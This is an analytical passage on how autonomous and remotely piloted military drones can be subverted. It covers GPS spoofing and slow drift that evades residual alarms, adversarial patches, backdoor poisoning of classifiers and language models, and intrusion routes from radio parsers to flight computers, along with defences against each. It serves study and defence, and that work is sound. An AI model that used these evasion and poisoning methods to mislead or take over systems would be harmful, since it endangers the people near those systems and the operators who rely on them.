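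Uniform software is easier to integrate but leaves the whole fleet open to a single attack. An army could instead run different software in different units, but Vignard writes that weapons from different suppliers may interact in ways nobody foresaw, and that testing them together is difficult and expensive.

Vignard also expects that, after a serious incident, the owners might ground a whole class of weapons while investigators work out whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an attack. An enemy might therefore need to subvert only one machine to put the rest out of use for a while, if the result was alarming enough.

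### A rough estimate of the harm

The factors in Scharre's account can be combined into a simple product, although he does not do this himself:

$$H = n \times r \times T$$

Here $n$ is the number of systems that share the flaw and that the attack reaches, $r$ is the number of harmful actions each one takes per hour, and $T$ is the *time to correction*, the number of hours from the first wrong action until someone or something stops the system. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

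An attack makes one supervised, armed drone strike a wrong object every five minutes, so $r$ is 12. Its operator stops it after five minutes, or one-twelfth of an hour:

$$H = 1 \times 12 \times \tfrac{1}{12} = 1$$

The same attack then reaches 200 unsupervised drones, which fly for two hours before they return to base:

$$H = 200 \times 12 \times 2 = 4{,}800$$

Most of this increase comes from the size of the fleet, not from the lack of supervision. If each of the 200 drones had an operator who stopped it within five minutes, the total would still be 200. The lack of supervision therefore multiplies the total by 24, while the flaw shared by all the drones multiplies it by 200.

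The figure of 4,800 is also too high for any real drone, because a drone runs out of ammunition. If each carries $m$ munitions, the estimate becomes

$$H = n \times \min(rT,\; m)$$

If each of the 200 unsupervised drones carries four munitions, together they can make at most 800 wrong strikes, which is four times the supervised total instead of 24 times. Limiting the munitions a machine carries therefore partly substitutes for human supervision.

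The formula treats all harmful actions as equally bad and assumes that the attack has already succeeded. To compare two designs, an owner must multiply each total by the probability of a successful attack on that design. In this example, the unsupervised fleet would do less expected harm only if its probability were less than a quarter of the supervised fleet's. Whether autonomy can lower the probability that far depends on how hard such attacks are and whether a machine that needs no operator gives the attacker fewer ways in.

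### How hard subversion is for the attacker

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studies cyber conflict, has written a theory of why cyberattacks tend to disappoint the states that launch them. He also warns about autonomous weapons in *Subverting Skynet* (2022), a peer-reviewed paper from the *14th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*, run by the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE. He argues that the rules and routines that determine how these weapons behave inevitably contain flaws, which an adversary can exploit to disable the weapons or turn them against their makers.

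Maschmeyer identifies three ways to subvert an autonomous weapon. An adversary can manipulate the algorithm while engineers are designing it, poison the data used to train it, or alter the physical objects to which the weapon responds. He found no technical fixes available at the time, so he proposes two strategic remedies: counterintelligence to catch attempts at subversion early, and human forces strong enough to defeat the autonomous ones if they go rogue. Both remedies reduce effectiveness, and an army that must be able to beat its own robots loses much of the saving that made them attractive. He therefore concludes that, for now, the strategic difficulties of deploying such weapons outweigh the opportunities.

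Tampering with the algorithm or the training data happens before launch, perhaps years before, so it also threatens remotely piloted drones that carry AI. The absence of a human matters after launch, because nobody is there to notice that the weapon is behaving oddly. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, noted that hardly anyone in debates on autonomous weapons had considered deliberate attacks of this kind a serious possibility. By June 2025, the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* was urging the United States to secretly poison the training data of its adversaries' military AI. The article does not show that any state has managed this.

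Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control in a cyber operation tends to lose some of the other two. He explains why in *Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate* (2022). The attacker needs time to learn how an unfamiliar system works and find its flaws. More intense effects take longer because they need deeper access, often to better-protected systems. Control is always precarious because the attacker works through machines that somebody else designed and runs. The operation must also stay hidden at least until it takes effect, since a victim who discovers it can repair the flaw or revoke the stolen access.

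Maschmeyer's cases fit the theory fairly well. The Stuxnet operation against Iran took two to five years to develop and still spread beyond its target. In 2017 the NotPetya virus cut Ukraine's gross domestic product by half a percentage point, but it spread so broadly because the attackers lost control of it. Russian hackers who tried to disrupt Ukraine's power grid during the 2022 invasion reused code from 2016, and the defenders found them before they could do any damage. Maschmeyer finds that four of the five major disruptive operations Russia carried out against Ukraine between 2014 and 2018 had no measurable strategic value.

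The trade-off Maschmeyer describes limits the attacker. It is easy to confuse with the owner's trade-off between a machine's reaction speed and human control, because both involve speed and control. Maschmeyer uses "speed" to mean how soon an attacker can have an operation ready, which may be a matter of months or years, while the owner of a defensive gun is concerned with seconds. The attacker wants control over somebody else's machine, while the owner wants a person to be able to stop his own. Taking people out of the loop to gain a few seconds therefore does not speed up the attacker's preparation, and the attacker's difficulties do not give the owner's crew more time to think.

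Maschmeyer's warning that subversion is a grave danger to autonomous weapons is compatible with his theory that subversion usually fails, if these weapons loosen some of the attacker's constraints. An armed fleet already carries the means to do intense damage, and an attacker with years of peace in which to prepare has less need of speed. Control remains hard, because an attacker would have to predict drones' behaviour in detail to make them strike their owner's headquarters. Making them unreliable takes much less knowledge, so sabotage is probably a more realistic threat than an attacker turning a fleet against its owner. People near the weapons would still be in danger, because armed machines that behave as neither side intended may kill them.

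### Healey's objection

Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official now at Columbia University, replied to Maschmeyer in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022). He accepts that the trade-offs exist but argues that they are not unique to subversion. American bomber commanders in the Second World War also had to balance the speed of an operation, the scale of the attack and their control over it. If ordinary military operations face the same trade-offs and still win wars, the trade-offs alone are not enough to show that cyber operations have little value.

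Healey also thinks secrecy is a fourth variable, which attackers trade against the other three. The Russian intelligence services that broke into the software company SolarWinds moved slowly to stay hidden. A Chinese group that broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange servers gained speed and scale by hardly trying to hide. When a weapon is out of contact and nobody is watching it, an attacker can put less effort into secrecy and more into the other three.

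Healey's most relevant criticism is about what he calls one-to-multitude attacks, in which a single operation reaches many victims because they all run the same software. The SolarWinds intrusion gave the attackers access to 18,000 organisations, of which they exploited over a hundred. Healey notes that the operations Maschmeyer himself rated most successful, NotPetya and the attack on the satellite company Viasat, were of this kind. A fleet of autonomous weapons with identical software would be an obvious target for such an attack. SolarWinds is also a reason for some caution about $n$ in the estimate above, since the attackers exploited only a small fraction of the victims they could reach.

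Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, answered that any operation relying on secret exploitation is subject to the trilemma, and that such operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. That may be true when a state has to improvise an attack in a crisis, but it is less reassuring about an attack prepared years earlier and left in place. Healey cites Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disrupt Iran's air defences by cyberattack on the morning of a larger assault. Such an operation does not need to win anything by itself, and it needs to work for only a few hours. None of the attacks discussed in the exchange involved an autonomous weapon, so applying either man's conclusions to autonomous weapons is an extrapolation.

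### A machine that needs no link

Autonomy can also protect a machine. A remotely piloted drone depends on its radio link from take-off to landing, and an enemy who breaks the link defeats the drone without finding a flaw in its software. A machine that can finish its task alone does not need the link. Vignard records the argument that jamming is a reason to want more autonomous weapons, because they would make an arsenal more resilient. Scharre agrees that where communications fail, autonomy could let uncrewed machines defend themselves or attack targets that appear.

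An enemy can also take over a link instead of breaking it, but stolen credentials are useless against a machine that accepts no orders after launch. Once the machine is on its way, breaking into the ground station or threatening, bribing or killing the operator doesn't help the enemy either.

A whole fleet can also share a vulnerable communications link, so the risk of a single flaw affecting every machine applies to remote control as well as autonomy. The attack on Viasat, just as Russia's invasion began in February 2022, permanently damaged the devices of customers who relied on its satellite service, including the Ukrainian military. A senior Ukrainian official spoke of a "huge loss of communications". Maschmeyer reports that a source in Ukraine saw no evidence of an effect on military operations, and that the attack mainly hurt others, such as operators of wind turbines across Europe.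 Even so, a drone force that steered every aircraft through one such service would have lost all of them at once.

The argument about long deployments looks weaker because extra time is of little use to an adversary who has no channel to the machine. If a drone receives no messages, the enemy can reach it only through its sensors or through something planted in it before launch.

To gain these advantages, owners give up the ability to recall the machine, since the channel they would use to stop it might also let a hijacker in. They could keep a channel that carries only an order to stop. A hijacker could then halt the machines but not redirect them, which is much better for the owners, though halting an enemy's whole fleet at the right moment would still be a considerable success. Scharre's hypothetical drone that requests approval first is another compromise. It needs only to send target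 data, perhaps an image, and receive an approval, which takes far less bandwidth than continuous piloting. The owners also have to remove the machine's other dependences on radio. A drone that flies without an operator but navigates by satellite is still vulnerable to jamming or spoofing of the satellite signal.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The clearest practical use of autonomy against jamming is *terminal guidance*, in which software steers the drone over the last stretch to its target, where its link to the operator is weakest. Radio signals in open air fade with the square of the distance, so if the operator and a jammer transmit with equal power, a drone 10 kilometres from the operator and 1 kilometre from the jammer receives the jamming 100 times more strongly than the operator's signal. Hills and buildings may also block the operator's signal as the drone descends.

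With terminal guidance, a drone's operator marks a target on the screen while the radio link still works. The software stores the target's appearance, finds it in each new camera image and steers towards it. Radio jamming does not affect the camera, so the drone can continue after losing the link.

In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, drones that lost their signal could continue using onboard vision. This is evidence that planners considered the technique good enough for an important operation, but it does not show how much terminal guidance raises the hit rate. Measuring that would require flying the same drones at the same kind of target under the same jamming, with the guidance on and off, and counting drones that never arrived as misses. A manufacturer's hit rate measured without those conditions would be weak evidence.

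Bondar's doubts about the technology are a reason for caution. So is the success of optical fibre as a competing way to counter jamming, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

Terminal guidance adds little to the damage a subverted drone could do. A drone that flies its last 500 metres at 25 metres per second acts without an operator for only 20 seconds, and a single-use drone carries one warhead. In the estimate, $m$ is therefore 1 and $T$ is very short. A drone that hunts over a wide area for hours resists jamming in the same way but has far more time to find a wrong target.

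### Exposures removed and added

| Exposure | Effect of taking the human out of the loop |
|---|---|
| Jamming of the control link | Autonomy removes it, if the machine can finish its task or return alone |
| Hijacking through the link, including with stolen credentials | Autonomy removes it only if the machine accepts no orders after launch |
| Jamming or spoofing of satellite navigation | The exposure remains, and no operator is there to notice that the position is wrong |
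| Deception of cameras and other sensors | The exposure grows, because nobody compares the image with the machine's conclusion |
| Flaws in software, training data and supplied parts | Remotely piloted machines have them too, but autonomy usually needs more code, and correction takes longer |
| Mistakes in the owners' own instructions | The exposure grows, because the owners cannot recall the machine or change its orders |

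Autonomy makes a successful attack more damaging, but it also changes the probability of one. Removing the link to a human operator closes some of the easiest ways to attack a drone. The remaining attacks mostly need more preparation, and some do much more damage when they succeed. No published figures show whether this trade-off generally favours autonomy, and the answer probably differs from one machine to another. The trade-off is most favourable for a single-use drone that acts alone for its last few seconds, and least favourable for a large fleet of armed machines that share software and patrol for days.

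Many machines will fall between the two designs, because their owners want them to obey orders when the link works and carry on when it fails. An enemy can attack such a machine through the link while it is connected and through its sensors when it is not, and can choose when to cut the link.

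## Attacks on what the machine senses

An enemy who has cut a drone's link can still steer it with false signals, even if its software has no flaws and has not been tampered with. The drone corrects any difference between its computed position and its route, so whoever controls the signals it uses to compute that position can control the correction. If false signals put the computed position 100 metres east of the true one, a drone that is on course will move 100 metres west.

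### Why civil satellite signals can be imitated

A satellite navigation receiver finds its position by comparing how long signals take to arrive from several satellites about 20,000 kilometres away, as WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) explains. For each satellite $i$, the receiver multiplies the apparent travel time by the speed of light, $c$, to get a distance $\rho_i$, and solves

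$$\rho_i = \lVert x - s_i \rVert + c\,b$$

Here $s_i$ is the satellite's position, which the receiver works out from data in the signal, $x$ is the receiver's own position and $b$ is the error in its clock. The three coordinates and the clock error are four unknowns, so the receiver needs signals from at least four satellites. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny changes in arrival time change the calculated position by a long way. A spoofer transmits imitation signals with the timing that a receiver would observe somewhere else, so the receiver solves its equations correctly but gets the wrong position.

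Civil signals can be imitated because their format is public and most of them carry no proof of origin. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, told *The Telegraph* that signals everyone can decode are also easy to fake with software, as reported in UNIAN's *Россия "угоняет" украинские дроны в воздухе и уводит их в сторону НАТО*. The genuine signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, and Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, note that a false signal needs only slightly more power to displace them. Military signals are encrypted and much harder to forge, but an enemy can still jam them.

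Faragher also described attacks on the clock. Russian transmitters sometimes send a date that is wrong by years or decades, which can make a drone's software freeze or restart. The attacker exploits a software flaw through the navigation antenna, without breaking into anything.

### The Texas field test

The best public evidence that spoofing can move an aircraft in flight comes from the University of Texas at Austin. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe a test they ran at White Sands Missile Range on June 19, 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about five feet long. Its software used a version of the Kalman filter to combine satellite readings with those from an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors.

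The ground controller ordered the drone to hover about 60 feet up, and it held its position automatically. From a hilltop 620 metres away, the team transmitted imitation signals closely aligned with the genuine ones, and the drone's receiver began following them at once. The team then altered the imitation signals to indicate false movement. As the estimated position drifted away from the hover point, the autopilot flew the drone in the opposite direction to compensate. A safety pilot stood by to keep the drone from drifting out of control.

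False satellite signals could disrupt the Hornet Mini's height control even though the drone measured its height only with the altimeter. Its filter used the satellite receiver's vertical speed to predict the next height, then corrected the prediction with the altimeter. In each of the last three demonstrations, the drone dropped sharply when the false signals indicated that it was rising. An engineer who adds a second sensor therefore has to check every route by which the first one can still affect the result.

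Shepard and colleagues achieved short-term control of a drone in three dimensions, but they had to know its true position to within metres, in real time. To fly it along a chosen path, an attacker would also have to model how the autopilot responds and estimate where the drone was meant to go. They concluded that it is difficult to control a drone precisely but not to make it crash.

It is less clear how typical the target was. Shepard and colleagues say the drone was in its "stock" configuration. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) gives the manufacturer's account that the drone's mode for flying without GPS was switched off. Both could be true if customers had to turn the mode on themselves. The test shows what can happen to a drone that relies on civil GPS signals and has no working defence against false ones.

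### The disputed capture of the RQ-170

One motive for the Texas project was an Iranian claim about the RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth surveillance drone that Iran obtained largely intact in December 2011. An anonymous Iranian engineer gave the fullest account in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot, and then gave it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran as if it were landing at its base in Afghanistan. He said the underside was damaged because the landing site's altitude differed from the base's by a few metres.

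American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the claim that Iran had hijacked the drone was "ludicrous". Experts in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* said that Iran would have had to find a stealth aircraft, jam its encrypted navigation signal at high altitude for a long time, and substitute a signal that the drone's systems would accept. Dennis Gormley of the University of Pittsburgh doubted that Iranian air defences could even detect the drone. James Lewis of CSIS thought the hijacking might have been possible with Russian or Chinese help. Most experts in the article considered a mechanical failure and a rough glide to the ground more likely. Iran replied that such a landing would have done more damage, though it displayed the drone with its landing gear hidden.

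Shepard and colleagues also call the Iranian account highly questionable. But they mention a conjecture that would get around the encryption. If the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on civil signals when it lost the military ones, an enemy could have jammed the military signals and forged the civil ones. The Texas test shows that forging civil signals is feasible, but provides no evidence that the RQ-170 had such a fallback. As of July 2012, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained how Iran got the drone intact. Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless present the spoofing as established fact, which goes well beyond the public evidence.

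### Ukrainian drones in Baltic airspace

In 2026 Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Ust-Luga and Primorsk, two Russian oil ports close to Estonia and Finland, and some of its drones came down in NATO countries. *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (Military Times, 2026) reported three such incidents within about 48 hours in March. One drone struck the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station, less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga. In May another drone hit an oil depot in Latvia, whose defence minister and prime minister later resigned. The same month, a Romanian fighter shot down a drone over Estonia. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reported at least four more drones in Baltic airspace on one night in November.

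There is good evidence that Russia interferes with satellite navigation in the region, although its government denies it. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) reports that, according to Lithuania's communications regulator, the number of spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, had grown from three in early 2025 to 36, with a reach of up to 450 kilometres. Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026) reports that researchers from Gdynia Maritime University and the University of Colorado independently traced interference to two sites on the Kaliningrad coast, both next to known Russian electronic-warfare units.

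Interference probably diverted many of the drones as well. According to Faragher, false signals place them deeper inside Russia than they are, so they correct their course to the west. The Texas team produced the same reversal. However, some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, and *Military Times* points out that such long flights magnify small navigational errors. The Kaliningrad antennas also cannot account for every case. Ust-Luga is roughly 700 kilometres from them, so if spoofing diverted the drones near the port, the signals presumably came from closer.

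The main dispute is whether Russia intends the drones to enter NATO airspace. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, says Russia redirects them deliberately. His Ukrainian counterpart, Andrii Sybiha, says Ukrainian investigations have proved this, but Ukraine has an obvious interest in blaming Russia for damage its own drones cause. Russia denies steering them and accuses the Baltic states of helping Ukraine attack. In March, Western officials were still calling the incidents accidents, and Ralf Ziebold of the German Aerospace Center described the interference as a defence against anything that navigates by satellite. Martins Vargulis, a former Latvian defence official, suggests in UNIAN's *Россия терроризирует НАТО украинскими дронами* that Russia may have discovered that stray drones are a cheap way to cause disorder and test NATO's reactions.

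The crash sites alone cannot show whether drones were diverted into Estonia deliberately, because signals that push drones west from Ust-Luga will send some of them there whatever the operators intend. Recordings of the false signals would be better evidence, especially if they showed that the operators chose positions that brought drones down in NATO countries when other positions would have protected the port equally well. A deliberate diversion would not need the precise control that the Texas team found so difficult, because a country is a much larger target than a runway.

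### The residual test and slow drift

Navigation software can check each satellite reading before using it. The difference between the measured position, $z$, and the predicted position, $x_p$, is called the *residual*, $r$. The standard test raises an alarm when

$$r^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} r > \tau, \qquad r = z - x_p$$

The matrix $S$ describes how large the residual should normally be, given the expected errors in the prediction and the reading, and $\tau$ is the alarm threshold. Dividing by $S$ makes a discrepancy of 10 metres count for more in an accurate system than in a poor one.

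Suppose the expected error is 5 metres on each of two horizontal axes, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The score is the squared length of the residual divided by 25. A threshold of 9.21 gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of genuine readings, because $e^{-9.21/2}$ is about 0.01. Ignoring random error, a spoofed jump of 30 metres scores 900/25, or 36, and sets off the alarm, but a step of 1 metre scores 1/25, or 0.04, and does not set it off.

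The test passes any discrepancy smaller than about 15 metres. Lowering the threshold would catch smaller discrepancies but cause more false alarms, and at one reading a second, the present setting already produces one every 100 seconds on average. Engineers can make the system wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but this slows its response.

An attacker can mislead a GPS receiver gradually, with a false signal that starts at the target's true position and slowly leads it away. Los Alamos National Laboratory described this method in 2003, according to *The Christian Science Monitor*. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) analyses covert attacks of this kind, in which the spoofer tries to avoid setting off alarms in both the drone's receiver and its navigation software.

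The software uses every reading that passes the test, and this is why drift works. If the false position moves a distance $d$ further from the truth with each reading, and the Kalman filter shifts its estimate a fraction $K$ of the way towards each one, then

$$r_n = (1-K)\,r_{n-1} + d \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{d}{K}$$

The calculation assumes that the inertial sensors track the drone's real movement between readings. With the reconnaissance drone's $K$ of 0.94 and a drift of 1 metre per reading, the residual settles at about 1.06 metres and the score at 0.05. After ten minutes at one reading a second, the estimate is about 600 metres wrong, and the score has never come close to triggering an alarm.

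If much better inertial sensors made the prediction reliable enough to lower $K$ to 0.05, the residual would climb towards 20 metres and cross the threshold after about 28 readings. Behzadan (2017), in *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks*, doubts that small drones can rely on this comparison, because it needs highly reliable inertial sensors and a threshold that adapts to conditions, both of which cost money.

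Software can also detect a steady drift by averaging the residuals, because random errors tend to cancel and the drift does not. In the first example, the average would reveal the drift after about 200 readings, when the drone is 200 metres off course. But a drift one-tenth as fast needs 100 times as many readings to detect, and the drone is 2 kilometres off course by then. Collecting those readings would take more than five hours, longer than many small drones can fly. Averaging therefore protects short flights better than long ones. Real sensors also have small steady errors that look just like a slow drift.

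A more dependable remedy is an independent source of position, one that the attacker does not control and that the software has not already corrected with satellite readings. An inertial estimate is not independent if the software keeps resetting it to match those readings.

### Defending navigation

*Signal authentication* adds an unpredictable digital signature to the satellite signal so that a receiver can check where it came from. This stops an attacker from fabricating signals, if the receiver checks the signature. It does not stop jamming, and it may not stop an attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them late, because their signatures are still valid even though their timing is wrong. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues wrote that proposals for authenticating civil GPS were years from use and would allow each signal to be checked only once every five minutes. Galileo, the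 European Union's satellite system, began a public authentication service in July 2025.

A receiver can look for physical signs of spoofing. A power meter detects an attacker whose signals overwhelm the genuine ones, but usually misses one whose signals are only slightly stronger. False signals also distort the pattern a receiver gets when it matches incoming signals against the expected code, though reflections from buildings and hills can look much the same. Special antennas can reject signals from suspicious directions, which is useful because satellites are spread across the sky while a spoofer usually transmits from one place. *Defense News* reported that newer Ukrainian long-range drones carry these antennas, along with cameras and inertial sensors. The antennas add cost and weight, and an attacker with several transmitters is harder to filter out.

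Inertial navigation uses no outside signals, so radio interference cannot affect it, but small errors accumulate. A constant error $b$ in measured acceleration produces a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$ after time $t$, so an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, becomes 1,800 metres after ten minutes. Inertial navigation can guide a drone through a short period of jamming, but a cheap unit cannot guide a flight of several hours unless something else corrects it.

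Visual navigation provides such a correction by matching camera images to a stored map or by tracking how the ground moves beneath the drone. It is immune to false satellite signals, but darkness, fog, snow and open water can leave it with nothing to match. Behzadan adds that an enemy could blind the camera with a laser or, over a small area, change the texture of the ground so that the software miscalculates the drone's movement. He presents these attacks as research problems and does not measure how often they would work. Altering the ground along a route of several hundred kilometres would be much harder than spoofing a radio signal over the same distance.

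When a machine combines sensors, an attacker has to deceive several of them consistently, and an attack on only one can be exposed. But if two sources disagree, the software still has to determine which is wrong. With three independent sources, it can follow the majority, as long as no single attack affects two of them. The Hornet Mini combined four kinds of sensor, so the number of sensors matters less than how the software combines them.

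An alarm also gives the enemy another fallback mode to trigger on purpose, and Behzadan warns that a hovering drone is easier to destroy or capture. Shepard and colleagues recommended pairing spoofing detection with a mode that lets the drone fly without GPS. They also proposed that civil drones over 18 pounds should have to withstand or detect four standard attacks in a laboratory. In his 2012 testimony to Congress, *Taking It to the House*, Humphreys called for much the same requirement but warned that no spoofing defence is foolproof. The four tests would be a useful minimum, but an adversary could use an attack they don't cover.

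### Altered objects and decoys

Radio defences do not protect against deception in the scene itself. An inflatable tank can mislead both people and machines because it looks like a tank. An *adversarial input*, by contrast, is an image or object altered to make a learned component misread it, often in a way that would not mislead a person. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) reproduces an example in which a person defeats an image classifier by wearing a printed picture.

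The attack works because a classifier adds up the effects of a very large number of pixels. Near a given image $x$, the effect of a small change $\delta$ on the score $f$ is roughly

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

where $g_i$ is the sensitivity of the score to pixel value $i$. Suppose an image has 150,000 pixel values, each with a sensitivity of 0.01 in one direction or the other, and each changes by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.02. If an attacker chooses the direction of each one, they add up to 7.5, which may well be enough to turn "truck" into "tank". A classifier can therefore do well in tests with random noise and still fail against a much less visible change that somebody has designed.

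An enemy on the ground has to alter the object a drone sees because he cannot edit the pixels in its camera, and the alteration has to work at different distances, angles and light levels. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign and caused a classifier to read it as a speed-limit sign. The attack succeeded in every laboratory image and in about 85 per cent of video frames from a moving car. However, the researchers had full access to the classifier, and the video was shot from roughly the distance at which people read road signs, so the result may not carry over to a drone looking for camouflaged vehicles from a kilometre up.

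DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) produced some of the more realistic evidence, as well as Armory, a software platform for testing defences against repeated attacks. *APRICOT* (2020), a dataset by Braunegg and colleagues that became one of the programme's public resources, contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patterns in public places. The patterns were meant to make object-detection software report things that were not there. It was very difficult to keep them effective in uncontrolled conditions, but they sometimes worked, mostly against the detectors they were designed for and occasionally against others.

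It therefore matters a good deal whether the enemy can obtain the classifier or something close to it, and Feldman and colleagues argue that he often can. Training a large model is expensive, so developers tend to start with one of the few good public models and adapt it to military images, which changes only a small part of the network. An adversary can download the same public model, study its weaknesses and expect some of them to remain in the weapon's version. This argument is plausible, and the occasional transfers in *APRICOT* fit it, but Feldman and colleagues do not measure how many weaknesses remain. They recommend using several different models for the same task, so that a pattern designed for one is less likely to defeat them all.

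A second type of sensor may also help. A thermal camera might show that a decoy tank is as cold as the field around it, but a real parked tank is cold too, and an enemy can put a heater in a decoy.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also poison a classifier's training data by inserting false examples before the machine is built. Crude poisoning makes the classifier less accurate in general, which ordinary tests may reveal. A *backdoor* is harder to find. The attacker adds examples that always pair an unusual mark with the wrong label, such as tanks with a certain symbol labelled "bus". The trained classifier still recognises ordinary tanks but misclassifies those with the symbol, so it can pass every test that does not include the symbol.

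The attacker may not need to corrupt much of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, although the larger models had trained on far more clean data. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and language models are not target-recognition systems, so the figure of 250 is not an estimate for drones. Still, the result is evidence that a larger dataset does not necessarily dilute the poison.

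Military training images are less exposed to tampering than text from the open internet, but their collectors do not control everything in them. The enemy chooses which of its vehicles to leave in view, and could paint the same mark on hundreds of real vehicles long before using it on a decoy. Systems that keep learning in the field give the enemy more chances to influence what they learn. Feldman and colleagues make a similar point about network intrusion detectors, which are easier to manipulate the more readily they adapt. Owners can record where each image came from, restrict who may change the labels, and freeze the model before deployment. These measures limit tampering with the dataset, but they do not control what the enemy shows to the camera.

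### Adversarial training and DARPA's SABER

The main defence against adversarial inputs is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack their own classifier during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. In symbols, they choose the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

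Here $y$ is the correct label, $L$ measures the classifier's error, and $\epsilon$ limits how much the attacker may change the image. As in the Caltech-JPL game, the designer prepares for the most damaging response from a defined adversary, so the protection depends on how that adversary is defined. Training against faint changes across the whole image does not necessarily protect against a bright sticker in one corner, and it does not protect against a convincing decoy.

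The protection is partial even against the attack in question. Bartoldson and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that their best classifier correctly identified 74 per cent of small test images under a standard set of attacks. Ordinary classifiers get nearly all of the same images right without an attack. A classifier that an adversary can mislead about a quarter of the time would be a poor sole basis for choosing a weapon's targets.

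Laboratory scores of this kind do not measure how often a complete military system would fail. DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to find out by building a *red team*, a group that attacks its own side's equipment to discover weaknesses, for military systems that use AI. DARPA's public description gives no failure rates, and detailed results may well remain secret, since an enemy could use a list of what misleads American target recognition.

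The red team is supposed to combine adversarial inputs with physical deception, cyberattacks and electronic warfare, which is more realistic than testing each one separately. For example, false satellite signals could lead a drone away from its real target and over a field of decoys. Its image classifier might reject most decoys in a laboratory test, but any target it chose here would be a decoy.

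## Attacks on software, radio links and suppliers

A decoy or a false satellite signal works only while the drone can detect it, but an enemy who changes the drone's software can affect every later decision, including how the drone interprets genuine readings. He can prepare the change long before the flight. To make it, he needs a way into the system, and usually a route from the part he reaches first to the part that flies the aircraft.

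### How an intrusion reaches the flight controls

Suppose the reconnaissance drone carries two computers. The mission computer handles the radio, the camera and the route, while the flight computer reads the motion sensors and drives the motors. A cable connects them because the mission computer has to send navigation commands to the flight computer.

Any program that accepts outside data is a possible entry point. The riskiest code is often the *parser*, which converts incoming data into a form the rest of the program can use. If a programmer reserves space for a short message and forgets to check the length, a longer message can overwrite neighbouring memory, and a carefully constructed one may make the computer run the sender's instructions. DARPA traces nearly 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a large public database to parsers, though the share in weapons may differ because the database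 mostly covers commercial and open-source software.

At this point the intruder controls one program on the mission computer. If the programs there can change each other's memory, he soon controls all of them. He can then send orders along the cable to the flight computer, and if that computer accepts any order in the correct format, he can fly the drone wherever he likes.

Researchers have carried out such attacks on cars. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage made a digital song that played normally on a PC but ran their code on a car's CD player. The car's internal networks were all connected, so they could then replace the software on its other computers. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Jeep through its mobile phone connection and disabled the transmission while a reporter was driving it on a highway.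 The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

A different design decision would have stopped the intruder at each stage:

| Stage | What the intruder gains | What would have stopped him |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | He runs his own instructions in the radio software | A parser that drops every malformed message, in a programming language that prevents writing outside the reserved memory |
| Movement between programs and computers | He reaches the route, the stored keys and the cable | An operating system that gives each program access only to what it needs |
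| Influence on flight | He gives orders to the flight computer | A single trusted program that controls the cable and forwards only authenticated orders |

The decisions in the last two rows still help if the parser has a flaw. They also help when an intruder starts inside the system, for instance in camera software from a dishonest supplier.

### The HACMS vehicles before the rebuild

DARPA tried out these decisions on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The researchers used *formal methods*, mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets a written specification. Unlike testing, which tries only some of the possible inputs, a proof covers all of them if its assumptions hold.

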